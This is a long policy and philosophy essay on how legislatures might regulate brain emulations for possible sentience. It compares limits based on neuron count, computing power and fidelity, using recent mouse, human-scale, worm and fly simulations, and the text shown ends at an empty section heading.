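The best-known fixed limit in this area of biology applies to human embryos. Under the 14-day rule, researchers must stop growing an embryo 14 days after fertilisation or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a band of cells that marks the future axis of the body. Britain put the limit into law in 1990, but it barely restricted research for about 25 years because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for anywhere near 14 days. In 2016 two laboratories kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days.

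Williams reports in *Human Stem Cell Research Guidelines Updated* that ISSCR dropped its own 14-day limit in 2021. It did not set a later limit. Its guidelines now ask academies, funders and regulators to lead public discussion. Under the guidelines, a specialised committee could consider individual proposals where the public broadly supports longer culture and the law permits it. The change did not affect national laws that contain the limit.

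The society abandoned the 14-day prohibition just as it was about to matter, which lends some support to the sceptical view that scientists respect a strict limit only until it gets in their way. But the guidelines still describe culture beyond 14 days as technically out of reach, so the society changed the rule before anyone could break it. The limit failed as a permanent barrier but worked as a tripwire, a milestone stated in advance that forces a review.

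A newer line, drawn by ISSCR in 2021, separated two kinds of embryo model, which are structures grown from stem cells to imitate an embryo. "Integrated" models included the cell types that form the placenta and other supporting tissues, and needed stricter oversight than models without them. New experiments soon made the distinction hard to sustain, according to BioNews' *Event Review ISSCR Embryo Models Working Group summary of findings and recommendations* (2025), and ISSCR abolished it after four years.

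Every three-dimensional embryo model now needs review in proportion to its complexity. Researchers must explain why a simpler model wouldn't do and propose a time limit linked to the developmental milestones they want to study. They report to the committee as they go, and can ask for an extension only if those reports are up to date. BioNews' *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis* records that the society also banned growing an embryo model to viability. This is the only flat ban, and it applies to a stage well beyond current work, while committees make the nearer decisions.

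### What carries over to emulations

A regulator of emulations could copy that structure. Small models might need no permission, larger ones might require notifying the authorities, and models of animals with a serious claim to sentience might require a full review. Prohibition could be reserved for some distant point, such as emulation of the human brain. The requirement to justify each step up in complexity would also be easy to apply. A laboratory that wants to emulate a mouse brain, for example, could have to explain why it couldn't answer its question by emulating a fish brain.

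The comparison with simple animals that the Asilomar participants wanted would work better for emulations than for organoids, because a fly emulation can be compared with a real fly, while an organoid has no corresponding adult animal. Signs of function should also be easier to monitor in software, because operators can record every variable in the model instead of sampling a few neurons with electrodes.

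The timing of organoid review transfers less well to emulation. Organoids mature over months, so the Stanford team could choose a connection that had not yet formed and stop before it did. An emulation copied from an adult mouse would have the adult's connections from its first run. If those connections matter, a review committee would have to decide from the design, before that run. The committee could review the model gradually only if the builders assembled it in parts or began with a crude version.

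Time limits would also have to count simulated time, added up across copies, because a computer might simulate 14 days of a mouse's life in an hour or in a year, depending on the hardware. Copying weakens the usual practice of approving one project at a laboratory, because an approved emulation could be run in places the committee doesn't know about. A licence would therefore have to cover each use of the file as well as its creation.

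Precaution is easier with an emulation in one respect, because it can be paused without losing anything. Ending an experiment on a grafted mouse usually means killing the mouse, and tissue in a dish dies without constant care. A regulator could therefore pause an emulation on weaker evidence than would justify ending an animal experiment, and let the work resume if the worry proved unfounded.

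## Limits set by neuron count, synapse count or computing power

A limit based on a model's size avoids disputes over whether the model counts as a particular species. A rule that counts neurons, for example, would place a model of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex below a model of a whole fly brain. Researchers have already run simulations as large as a mouse cortex, and a few as large as a human brain, so it is possible to check what such a rule would have stopped.

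### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex at SC25, a supercomputing conference. The simulation ran on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) reports that it had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 connected brain regions.

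The neurons are unusually detailed for a model of this size. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who led the American side, told GeekWire that each one is a tree of hundreds of interacting compartments, so the program tracks activity along a neuron's branches as well as whether it fires. According to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, the documentation for the team's simulator, each neuron's shape comes from a reconstruction of a real neuron. The main ion channels sit around the cell body, and a simplified artificial axon replaces the real one.

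The wiring is much less realistic. Nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole mouse cortex, so the team inferred them. They took the properties of the cells from one Allen Institute database and the pathways between regions from another, and built the network from rules about which populations of neurons connect to which. The software then placed each synapse at a random point on the receiving neuron. The result resembles a mouse cortex statistically, but its individual connections don't copy those of any particular mouse.

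At full scale, Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. Arkhipov considered this fast, because models with so much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the simulated activity as a resting state. The model's connections can't change with experience, and it has no neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave) or detailed sensory input. Arkhipov warned that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make the model complete or accurate.

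### Machines and models of monkey and human size

The best-known machine of supposedly monkey scale is Darwin Monkey, a neuromorphic computer that engineers at Zhejiang University in China unveiled in 2025. Neuromorphic chips imitate spiking neurons in hardware. The university says the machine has 15 servers with 64 chips each, supports more than two billion neurons in total and typically draws about 2,000 watts. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* roughly equates it with a macaque. This overstates the machine's scale, since a macaque has about six billion neurons.

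Darwin Monkey has just over 100 billion synapses, or about 50 per neuron, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). The mouse cortex model on Fugaku has more than 2,500 per neuron. Darwin Monkey therefore has some 200 times as many neurons as the Fugaku model but only about four times as many synapses, so a legislature would get very different results depending on which it counted.

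These figures also describe the hardware's capacity, which can be used for things other than simulating brains. The university says the machine can simulate the brains of worms, zebrafish, mice and macaques at various scales, but it also runs a version of the DeepSeek language model. A limit on machine capacity would apply equally to both uses.

The newest human-scale simulation dates from September 2026. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, report a run with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They started from brain scans. The program divides the brain into about 20,000 blocks and gives each block of cortex a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter. It sets the odds that neurons in two blocks connect using diffusion imaging, a kind of MRI that shows the paths of the brain's large fibre bundles.

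Each block contains point neurons, simple units that sum their inputs and fire at a threshold. The program draws the strength and delay of each synapse from a normal distribution and keeps them fixed during the run. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought there was too little evidence to set its parameters for a whole brain. They ran a normal and an epileptic version. They acknowledge that the output of such models appears not to match the signals that brain scanners record.

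This model has as many neurons as a human brain, but its wiring is closer to that of a random network with the large-scale layout of a human brain. An earlier model, which Feng and colleagues describe as the Digital Brain, also had 86 billion neurons but only 47.8 trillion synapses. A limit of 50 trillion synapses would have allowed the earlier model and stopped this one, and it is hard to see what moral difference between them the limit would have reflected.

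Simulations with large neuron counts were already being run more than a decade ago. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists a series that began with a mouse-scale cortex of 8 million neurons and went on to a cat's visual cortex with 1.6 billion neurons and almost 900 billion synapses. Another simulation, on Japan's K computer, had 1.86 billion neurons and took about 41 minutes to simulate one second. A ban on models with more neurons than a mouse would have stopped all but the smallest of these, although hardly anyone would now call them emulations of a cat or a monkey.

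### Where a neuron count would stop the sequence

For whole brains, a limit of half a million neurons would have the same effect as one of 50 million, because none of the planned stages lies between the fly, at about 140,000 neurons, and the mouse, at about 70 million. Any limit in that range would exempt the worm, the fly and the larval zebrafish and cover the mouse and everything after it.

A limit based on neuron count alone can't always separate the animals that legislators want to treat differently. European animal research law covers larval zebrafish but exempts flies, and no neuron limit could do the same, because a fly has more neurons than a larval zebrafish. Similarly, any limit low enough to forbid human emulation would also forbid elephant emulation. An elephant has about 257 billion neurons, by an estimate that Zanichelli and colleagues cite, three times as many as a human. Nobody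 seems to be planning to emulate an elephant, so this second problem weakens the rationale for the limit more than its practical use.

Partial models cause more practical difficulty. The Fugaku model covers the whole mouse cortex, which contains only about a seventh of the mouse's neurons. A limit of 20 million neurons would exempt this model but apply to a far cruder model of the whole brain. If feeling in mammals depends mainly on the cortex, as many researchers think, that limit would exempt the part that matters most. A limit of one million would cover the cortex model and still exempt the cubic millimetre of tissue, which seems about right.

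Developers could also get under a limit by splitting a model into two programs that each simulate half a brain and exchange signals. The two would work as one brain but count separately, so the rule would have to add together all the parts that exchange signals during a run.

Synapses are harder to count than neurons. Most simulators store a record for each synapse, but Feng and colleagues' program can regenerate a neuron's synapses from a stored random seed each time the neuron fires, then discard them. The same seed always yields the same synapses, so the network behaves as if they were stored permanently. In a test on part of the brain, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth. An inspector who estimated the number of synapses from memory use would therefore get a figure that was far too low.

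### A cap on computing power

Regulators already use computing power to decide which AI models need attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to warrant extra duties for its developer if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic, and FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. The threshold determines which models the extra duties cover, and developers may still exceed it. The same figure can illustrate what a cap of that size would allow, although the Act was not written for emulations.

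Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s, using either point neurons or neurons with five compartments. For the whole brain they give a round figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (0.1 petaFLOP/s). At that rate, one simulated mouse-year takes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow roughly 3,000 mouse-years, or some 1,500 mouse lifetimes at two years each.

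The table extends the estimate to other species on the assumption that each neuron takes as much computing power to simulate as a mouse neuron. This assumption is rough, because the power needed depends heavily on how many synapses a neuron has and how often it fires.

| Original animal | Neurons | Simulated years within 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 800,000 to 11 million |
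| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 570,000 to 7.5 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1,100 to 15,000 |
| Rhesus macaque | 6 billion | 13 to 180 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 to 12 |

A cap of this size would not stop the sequence at any species, because it limits the total amount of simulated life. Even a human emulation could run for about a year before reaching it, which is long enough to suffer. Ruling out a single day of human emulation at the lowest rate in the table would require a cap of about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than a mouse emulation would need for a year at the round figure above.

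The amount of computation also depends heavily on the model's level of detail. Feng and colleagues estimate that the Fugaku simulation ran at 7.31 petaFLOP/s. If that figure and the 32-fold slowdown describe the same run, each simulated second took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. This is over 2,000 times the estimate for the entire mouse brain, though the model has only a seventh as many neurons. The cap that allows 3,000 simulated years of a crude mouse brain would allow about 16 months of this cortex, which Fugaku would take more than 40 years to simulate.

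A cap on computing power would give developers a reason to use the simplest model neurons they could. People who think simpler neurons make an emulation less likely to feel anything may welcome that, but people who worry about damaged or distorted copies won't. Counting operations also doesn't show how much detail a faithful model needs.

The human-scale model is the largest by neuron count, but it would fall far below the cap on computing power unless someone ran it for a long time. The main phase of its run took a little under 50 minutes at 24.44 petaFLOP/s, or about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the cap would allow some 140,000 such runs. Feng and colleagues don't say how much simulated time one run covered.

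Drafters would also have to decide which computing to count. The AI Act counts the computing used in training, when developers adjust a model's parameters. That makes sense for a language model, whose abilities come from training, but an emulation takes much of its structure from a brain, and it would feel anything it felt while running. A rule that copied the Act's wording might exclude nearly all of the relevant computing.

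A cap on computing speed would work even less well than a cap on total computation, because a developer could stay under any FLOP/s limit by running the model more slowly. The Fugaku simulation already runs 32 times slower than real time. If an emulated mouse felt pain, it would presumably feel the same pain at any speed.

### Whether more neurons mean more feeling

Some people defend neuron counts as a proxy for sentience, or for moral weight, meaning how much an animal's experiences should count relative to those of others. They point out that every animal anyone seriously believes to be sentient has neurons. More neurons allow more elaborate processing, which may allow richer or more intense experience. If every part of a brain that processes pain adds to the pain, an animal whose brain has more such parts would feel more pain. Counts also exist for many species, and they are less open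 to bias than people's sympathies, which favour animals with fur and large eyes.

Taken literally, the neuron-count proxy would make one human count as much as about 1,200 mice, one mouse as much as 500 flies, and one elephant as much as three humans. Most people would accept that a human counts for more than a mouse and a mouse for more than a fly, but not that an elephant counts for more than a human.

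A limit could count only the neurons that matter for feeling, but choosing them requires the kind of theory that the count was supposed to make unnecessary. One option is to count only cortical neurons. Of the 86 billion neurons in the human-scale model, Feng and colleagues assign about 16 billion to the cortex and 70 billion to the rest of the brain. Most of those 70 billion belong to the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and people can lose much of it without losing consciousness. The elephant's larger total also comes mostly from its cerebellum, so a cortical count would rank humans above elephants. But flies and fish have no such cortex and would score zero, a result that anyone who thinks feeling depends on the midbrain would reject.

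Comparisons within a species also raise a problem for using neuron count as a proxy for suffering. People differ considerably in how many neurons they have, yet nobody supposes that people with more neurons suffer more from the same burn. Extra neurons may make an animal better at telling one pain from another, or at remembering pain and planning around it, without making the pain worse.

Neuron count is an even weaker proxy for software. Mouse and monkey neurons are at least similar cells, but a "neuron" in a computer model can be a tree of hundreds of compartments or a single number compared with a threshold, and both count as one. If an engineer runs every simulated neuron twice, in step, to catch hardware errors, the count doubles, but it would be strange to say that the simulated animal hurts twice as much. Some philosophers would accept that conclusion because they think two copies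 of a mind contain twice the experience, but they would still need to explain why a backup that never diverges makes a second mind.

The dispute is largely about whether experience accumulates with neural activity or depends on a kind of organisation that a brain either has or lacks. Counts are useful for estimating moral weight in the first case, at least among brains with similar designs, but much less useful in the second. The human-scale simulation illustrates the second case, because it has the right number of neurons but very little of the structure. Counts seem most defensible as weak evidence against rich experience when the number of neurons is very small, because a large number does not make rich experience likely.

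### A use for scale lines

A scale line can still be useful if crossing it leads to further questions instead of settling the matter. It takes one sentence to state, and developers usually know before they start which side of it a project will fall on. An official needs no theory of consciousness to read neuron and synapse counts, which the Fugaku team put in the title of its paper.

A legislature could, for instance, require developers to notify a regulator before running any model with more than a million neurons. This rule would cover the mouse cortex and the human-scale simulation, but not the worm, fly or larval zebrafish, unless a separate rule covered them. After a false alarm, the developer would only have filed an unnecessary form. A prohibition at the same number would have stopped the epilepsy simulation to protect a statistical network that gives little reason to suspect feeling.

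The rule would need a careful definition of a neuron. Darwin Monkey runs its language model on spiking neurons, so a rule for "spiking neurons" would cover a chatbot. It would be better to count only models built from data on an animal's nervous system, which are also the ones that the principle of analogy gives a reason to worry about.

Monitoring supercomputers would be a second check, but it would catch only the largest projects. The human-scale model needs at least 4,608 of LineShine's nodes, and few institutions have anything comparable. A model of a mouse brain with simple neurons could run without a supercomputer. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it needs one to two terabytes of memory. The newest single processor they mention holds 288 gigabytes and is fast enough for the arithmetic, so four to seven of them would hold the model, although the links between them might slow it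 down.

A record of computing use would still help regulators limit copies, because a thousand runs of one mouse emulation use about a thousand times as much computing as a single run of the same length. If the licence fixes a model's level of detail, a regulator could convert total computing use into simulated mouse-years and limit those.

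## Limits set by how faithful the copy is

Large brain simulations are becoming easier to run. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a simulation of a macaque's whole brain could fit on the supercomputer Fugaku, though making it realistic would take far more data. To distinguish such a model from a real copy, a legislature would need to set a minimum level of fidelity. Neuroscientists and futurists have published two scales that could supply the wording, but both measure technical progress rather than sentience.

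### The 2008 scales

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) first gave formal definitions of simulation and emulation in *Whole Brain Emulation*. Suppose a brain's state x changes by a rule f, given inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A model simulates the brain if it produces nearly the same outputs when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain if its own rule is also f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

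A copy probably can't match a real brain spike for spike, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and two chaotic systems that start almost alike soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. By that standard, a faithful copy of a mouse would behave as that mouse might have behaved.

"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be modelled. Level 1 represents information as classic AI does, without neurons. Level 2 has brain regions joined by pathways, and level 3 has populations of neurons with averaged activity. Level 4 adds individual spikes, level 5 ion channels and membrane voltages, and level 6 concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Levels 7 to 9 add proteins, level 10 single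 molecules, and level 11 quantum interactions. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most experts thought emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9.

All these answers assume what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that what happens at one scale doesn't depend on the fine detail below it. An engineer can predict what a computer program will do without tracking the currents in the chips, but predicting turbulent water requires tracking its small-scale motion too. If brains are like computers, a copy becomes faithful at some level of detail, and that level is a natural place for a fidelity line. If they are more like turbulent water, a model that leaves out the smallest scales can't be an emulation.

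A separate scale describes what the model achieves. It starts with parts lists and scans, which are only data. The first running model is a "functional brain emulation", which produces basic activity typical of the species, such as a sleeping or waking state. Next comes a model with the species' full range of behaviour and learning, and then one that resembles a particular animal more than it resembles any other. At the top are a model that can fill a person's social role, a "mind emulation" with the same kind of subjective experience as the original, and a continuation of the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom largely did not examine these last three.

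A law on sentience would ideally use mind emulation as its trigger, but nobody knows how to check for it. Waiting until an emulation resembles a particular animal would be too late, because an emulation of a generic mouse could still be in pain. Functional brain emulation seems the most sensible trigger among the milestones a laboratory could verify, since there is much less reason to expect experience in a model with nothing like a waking state.

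A detailed copy can still be wrong. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, criticised the document in a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation*. He said it concentrated on scanning the brain's structure and did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out how an unknown system turns inputs into outputs. A model that included every ion channel but had the wrong values for them would rank high for detail and still be a bad copy.

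### The 2025 minimum

Zanichelli and colleagues rate biological realism on seven dimensions: connectivity, share of neurons, cell types, plasticity (how connections change), neuron detail, neuromodulation and time resolution. The project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), describes the requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". The model must include approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, have diverse cell types, use at least point neurons and run at the timescale of spikes. Plasticity and neuromodulation are not required. These requirements roughly match level 4 of the 2008 list, the low end of what the workshop expected.

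The website also defines "whole brain" more strictly than the report. It requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, while the report requires only 90% of the neurons. The best-known fly model has just over 127,000 neurons, or about 91% of the fly's 140,000, so it counts as a whole brain under the report's definition but not the website's. A legislature that copied the standard would have to choose between the two definitions.

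Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, sets a stricter standard, which he calls biologically faithful emulation. It adds detailed multi-compartment neurons, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, non-neural cells and a virtual body.

The Fugaku simulation of the mouse cortex does not meet even the lower bar. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Arkhipov, published their report two months before the simulation appeared, but its builders describe it in enough detail to place it on each dimension.

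| Dimension | Minimal brain emulation | Fugaku mouse cortex | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Accurate map of synapses | Statistical rules based on partial data | No |
| Share of neurons | 90% or 95% | About 14% of the mouse brain | No |
| Cell types | Diverse | Varied, from a database of real cells | Probably |
| Neuron detail | At least point neurons | Hundreds of compartments each | Yes, easily |
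| Time resolution | Timescale of spikes | Spikes and changing membrane voltages | Yes |
| Plasticity | No requirement | None | Not applicable |
| Neuromodulation | No requirement | None | Not applicable |

If the builders claimed to emulate only the cortex, their model would no longer fail on its share of neurons, but it would still fail on wiring. The human-scale simulation by Feng and colleagues has the full number of neurons and also fails on wiring. A regulator should therefore apply each requirement separately. In an average score, the Fugaku model's very detailed neurons could offset its randomly placed synapses, even though detail inside the cells can't supply the missing connections.

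### Which details matter for sentience

Functionalists think a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. For pain, the role might be that injury causes it, it interrupts what the animal is doing, and the animal tries to make it stop. With a definition this broad, a coarse model of a few brain regions might feel pain, as might software that copies no brain, so the fidelity line would lie well below the 2025 minimum. Someone who thinks the role depends on exact timing or chemistry would put the line higher, perhaps at level 5 or 6 of the 2008 list.

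Functionalists could also disagree about whether an emulation needs plasticity to feel pain. Pain normally teaches an animal to avoid its cause, which a model with fixed synapses can't learn to do. But people who can no longer form new memories still feel pain, so a lack of plasticity is only weak evidence that a model doesn't.

Integrated information theory (IIT), by contrast, ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure. It measures this structure by Φ, which is roughly how much the system's parts do together beyond what they do separately. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) gives the usual reading, that standard computers lack the structure needed for a high Φ. A perfect mouse emulation on such a machine would have the computer's causal structure, not the mouse's, so better software wouldn't make it conscious. A regulator who accepted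 IIT would inspect the hardware, because the same emulation might count as conscious on a machine with a different physical design.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) offers a functionalist reply that accepts IIT's starting point, that the relevant structure must belong to the system itself. But under IIT, a system can be conscious at only one grain of description, the one at which it is most irreducible. The paper leaves open the possibility of more than one, so a program's organisation might count as well as that of the circuits running it.

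The paper also argues that anyone who thinks the material matters should identify what it contributes. If another medium could do the same job, the difference in material is not decisive. If consciousness depends on precise continuous changes, a model must reproduce those changes closely. If it depends on physics that no computer can calculate, digital models may fail however detailed they are, though analogue devices might not.

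On biological views, only living tissue can have experiences, so software can never be sentient, however detailed it is. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists this as a consideration against the possibility of digital minds, along with the chance that a theory nobody has thought of yet rules them out. One consideration on the other side is that it would be parochial to assume that only non-digital materials can support experience.

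A successful emulation might not settle the dispute. Sandberg and Bostrom write that mind emulation assumes that different physical systems can have the same mental state, and suggest that enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence for that assumption. But supporters of IIT can accept that a perfect emulation would behave just like the original and still deny that it feels anything, so its behaviour gives them no reason to change their minds.

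We can draw a line despite these disagreements. If a biological view is right, or if IIT is right and the emulation runs on an ordinary computer, the software feels nothing, however faithful the copy. Those theories lower the probability that an emulation is sentient, but they give no reason to prefer one fidelity line to another. The choice of line matters mainly if some form of functionalism is true, so it should be based on functionalist theories. Some of them imply that even quite coarse models could be sentient, so the coverage line should be low.

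### A rule with two axes

Fidelity alone is a bad basis for a prohibition, because it would put an excellent copy of a worm under stricter control than a rough copy of a human, although the copy of the worm has at most the sentience of a worm. A better rule would combine the standing of the original animal with the fidelity of the copy. The table shows one version, which uses the 2025 minimum as its fidelity threshold.

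| Original animal | Model below the minimum | Minimal emulation or better |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, fly | No permission needed | Notify the regulator |
| Larval zebrafish, mouse, monkey | Notify the regulator | Licence needed |
| Great ape, human | Notify the regulator | Prohibited |

The rows follow the species in European research law, with humans added. A legislature could use neuron counts instead of species. Three hard cases show how the rule would work.

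The first is a faithful fly, an emulation that meets even Schons's standard. The developer would only have to notify the regulator, because researchers may experiment on real flies without a licence. This is defensible as long as real flies remain unprotected, and notification would let the regulator find the emulations if the law on insects changed. The fly that Eon Systems demonstrated in March 2026 did not meet this standard. According to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), the virtual body came with its walking and grooming already programmed, and the brain model mainly switched these routines on. The foundation adds that the field has no agreed criteria for success, so for now a developer's claim to have built a faithful fly would be hard to confirm or refute.

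A crude mouse emulation might model all 70 million neurons as point neurons and draw their wiring from statistical rules. A species line would treat it as a mouse. The two-axis rule would require only notification, which seems right because the principle of analogy depends on the copy having the original's causal structure. A functionalist with a broad definition of pain could object that statistical rules preserve the pathways between brain regions, and that these might be enough for pain. This objection is reasonable, but much weaker if the model has no body and receives no signals of injury. If its builders added both, the regulator would already know about the project and could ask for a review.

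The third case is a mouse emulation that is complete except for neuromodulation. Schons's standard requires interacting neuromodulators, so it would exempt this model. Under the 2025 minimum, the model counts as an emulation and needs a licence. The lower standard gives the better result, since nobody can say that the omission makes the model unable to suffer. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin affect arousal and mood, so without them the model might never reach anything like a waking state. But brains also produce their own opioids, which dampen pain, and a mouse without them might hurt more. If an omission did reduce suffering, the regulator could reflect that in the licence conditions. An outright exemption would reward developers for leaving out one component, which they could restore later with a software update.

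### Crude copies that might suffer

The two-axis rule assumes that a less faithful copy deserves less caution. Metzinger fears that the first conscious machines would be defective and would experience their defects, which suggests that a less faithful copy deserves more caution. A damaged copy might have pain circuits that never switch off, or be unable to show distress in a way its operators would recognise.

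The risk that a crude copy will suffer depends on what kind of copy it is. A statistical network with random connections gives little reason to expect any experience. A nearly complete copy gives much more, because it may have most of what produces feeling, and it may also lack something that keeps feeling within normal limits. The risk of suffering may therefore be greatest somewhere short of full fidelity.

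This is a reason not to forbid only the most faithful copies. Such a ban would let laboratories build the defective versions but not the healthy one. It would also make distress harder to detect, because an inspector can compare a faithful copy of a mouse with a real mouse but has no living animal to compare with a damaged copy.

The rule in the table has a milder version of this problem. A mouse emulation with accurate wiring but only 85% of the neurons would fall below the minimum and need no licence, although such a near miss should cause concern. A legislature could fix this by requiring a licence for any vertebrate model that takes its wiring for most of the brain from a real connectome, even if it falls short in other respects. The prohibition on great ape and human emulations could use the same threshold. The statistical models, including the Fugaku simulation and the human-scale one,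 would still be exempt from licensing.

### Fidelity as the purpose of the research

Researchers can object that fidelity is their goal, so any limit on it would stop them just before they succeeded. This objection would be strong if the limit applied to every species. Zanichelli and colleagues want to copy small animals in as much detail as possible to learn which details can be left out of copies of larger ones. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the project, puts the cost of emulating a brain with under a million neurons in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It says researchers must learn which structures are essential before they move on to mammals.

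A fidelity limit on flies would block that work. It might also block research that a regulator needs. Schons hopes that brain models could reveal which patterns of firing make a life miserable or blissful. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that the first emulations may need finer detail than later ones, since nobody will yet know what is safe to omit. A limit based on detail alone would restrict early models more than later ones, even if they were equally likely to be sentient. The two-axis rule avoids these problems by allowing fidelity to increase freely in worms and flies.

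The objection has less force for mice, because a licence requirement doesn't forbid a successful emulation. Some research, such as the human-scale simulation of epilepsy, also proceeds without a faithful copy. Psychiatric drugs are a harder case. Many act on dopamine, serotonin or similar systems, so a model without neuromodulation would be of little use for testing them. The features that make a mouse emulation medically valuable may therefore also make suffering more likely, and a regulator would have to weigh the medical value against the risk of suffering in each licence application.

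The objection is correct for human emulation. A ban that started at the minimum, or at the use of a real connectome, would stop the work before it produced a faithful copy, which is what the ban's supporters want.

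## The worm and fruit fly models, and whether they already cross a line

Most of the limits considered so far would allow models of worms and flies, because these animals have small nervous systems and almost no legal protection. Worms and flies are also the only animals with both a complete wiring map and working models built from it, so if an emulation can be a sentience candidate, the first one may already be running.

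### Forty years with the worm's wiring map

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons by the usual count, roughly half of them in its head. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, after some 15 years of tracing cells by hand on printed micrographs, but nobody has yet built a faithful emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe that first map as a composite of five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. It contained about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells.

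OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, built a simulated worm nervous system and a body that can crawl, but in its published design, signals run only from the neurons to the muscles, with no feedback from the body. BAAIWorm, released in 2024, includes that feedback. Its 136 model neurons drive 96 muscles in a soft virtual body, and the body's movement changes what the neurons sense. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical as a real one does.

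BAAIWorm's neurons are detailed, with 14 types of ion channel, but they are based on little data. Its builders checked five neurons against electrode recordings from real cells and extended the results to the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. Many different settings can produce a similar match, so the fit doesn't show that the model produces this activity the same way the worm does.

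The worm is also hard to copy from its wiring. Few of its neurons fire spikes, and many signal with graded voltages instead. It has more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act on cells without a synapse between them, and no worm simulation includes them. When one laboratory stimulated neurons individually and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs, the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so a model that pools data from many animals may not match any of them.

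Recordings that could fill these gaps are still sparse. One of the larger studies recorded about 150 head neurons at a time, sampling each less than twice a second. In 2023 researchers proposed stimulating every neuron in turn to work out how it converts inputs into outputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments.

Others have tried to predict the worm's neural activity without modelling its biology. Artificial neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms can forecast about 20 time steps of roughly 0.7 seconds each. The researchers estimate that forecasting 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even then, the result would be a simulation in the strict sense, because it would predict the worm's neural activity without necessarily reproducing its inner workings.

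### How the whole-brain fly model works

The best-known fly model includes nearly all of the brain's neurons but represents each in very little detail, the opposite trade-off to BAAIWorm's. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built it in four steps, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*.

1. They took the wiring from FlyWire, a map of one female fly's brain, which gives the number of synapses from each neuron to every other. The model has 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.
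2. They gave each neuron a sign. Software had already predicted from the microscope images which neurotransmitter each synapse releases. If most of a neuron's output sites appeared to release GABA or glutamate, the whole neuron counted as inhibitory. All others counted as excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin.
3. They set the strength of each connection, w, by multiplying its synapse count by the sign and by 0.275 millivolts, a constant for the whole brain.
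4. They gave every neuron the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" equations, in which a neuron adds up its inputs while its voltage leaks back towards rest.

In symbols, dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T and dg/dt = −g/τ. Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it has recently received. When an upstream neuron fires, g jumps by w after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, then fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The voltage responds more slowly, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets to −52 and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. With these values, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a spike at the same moment, or if fewer deliver spikes repeatedly in quick succession.

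Real fly neurons differ in all these respects, but nobody has measured the values cell by cell. Shiu and colleagues took the model's values from earlier studies of flies, except for the 0.275 millivolts. They tuned that value so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive the motor neuron MN9 to about 80% of its maximum. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

Each run of the model covers one second. All the neurons start silent and stay that way unless the experimenters stimulate some of them. This simplification matters when asking whether the model is sentient.

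### How well it predicts a live fly

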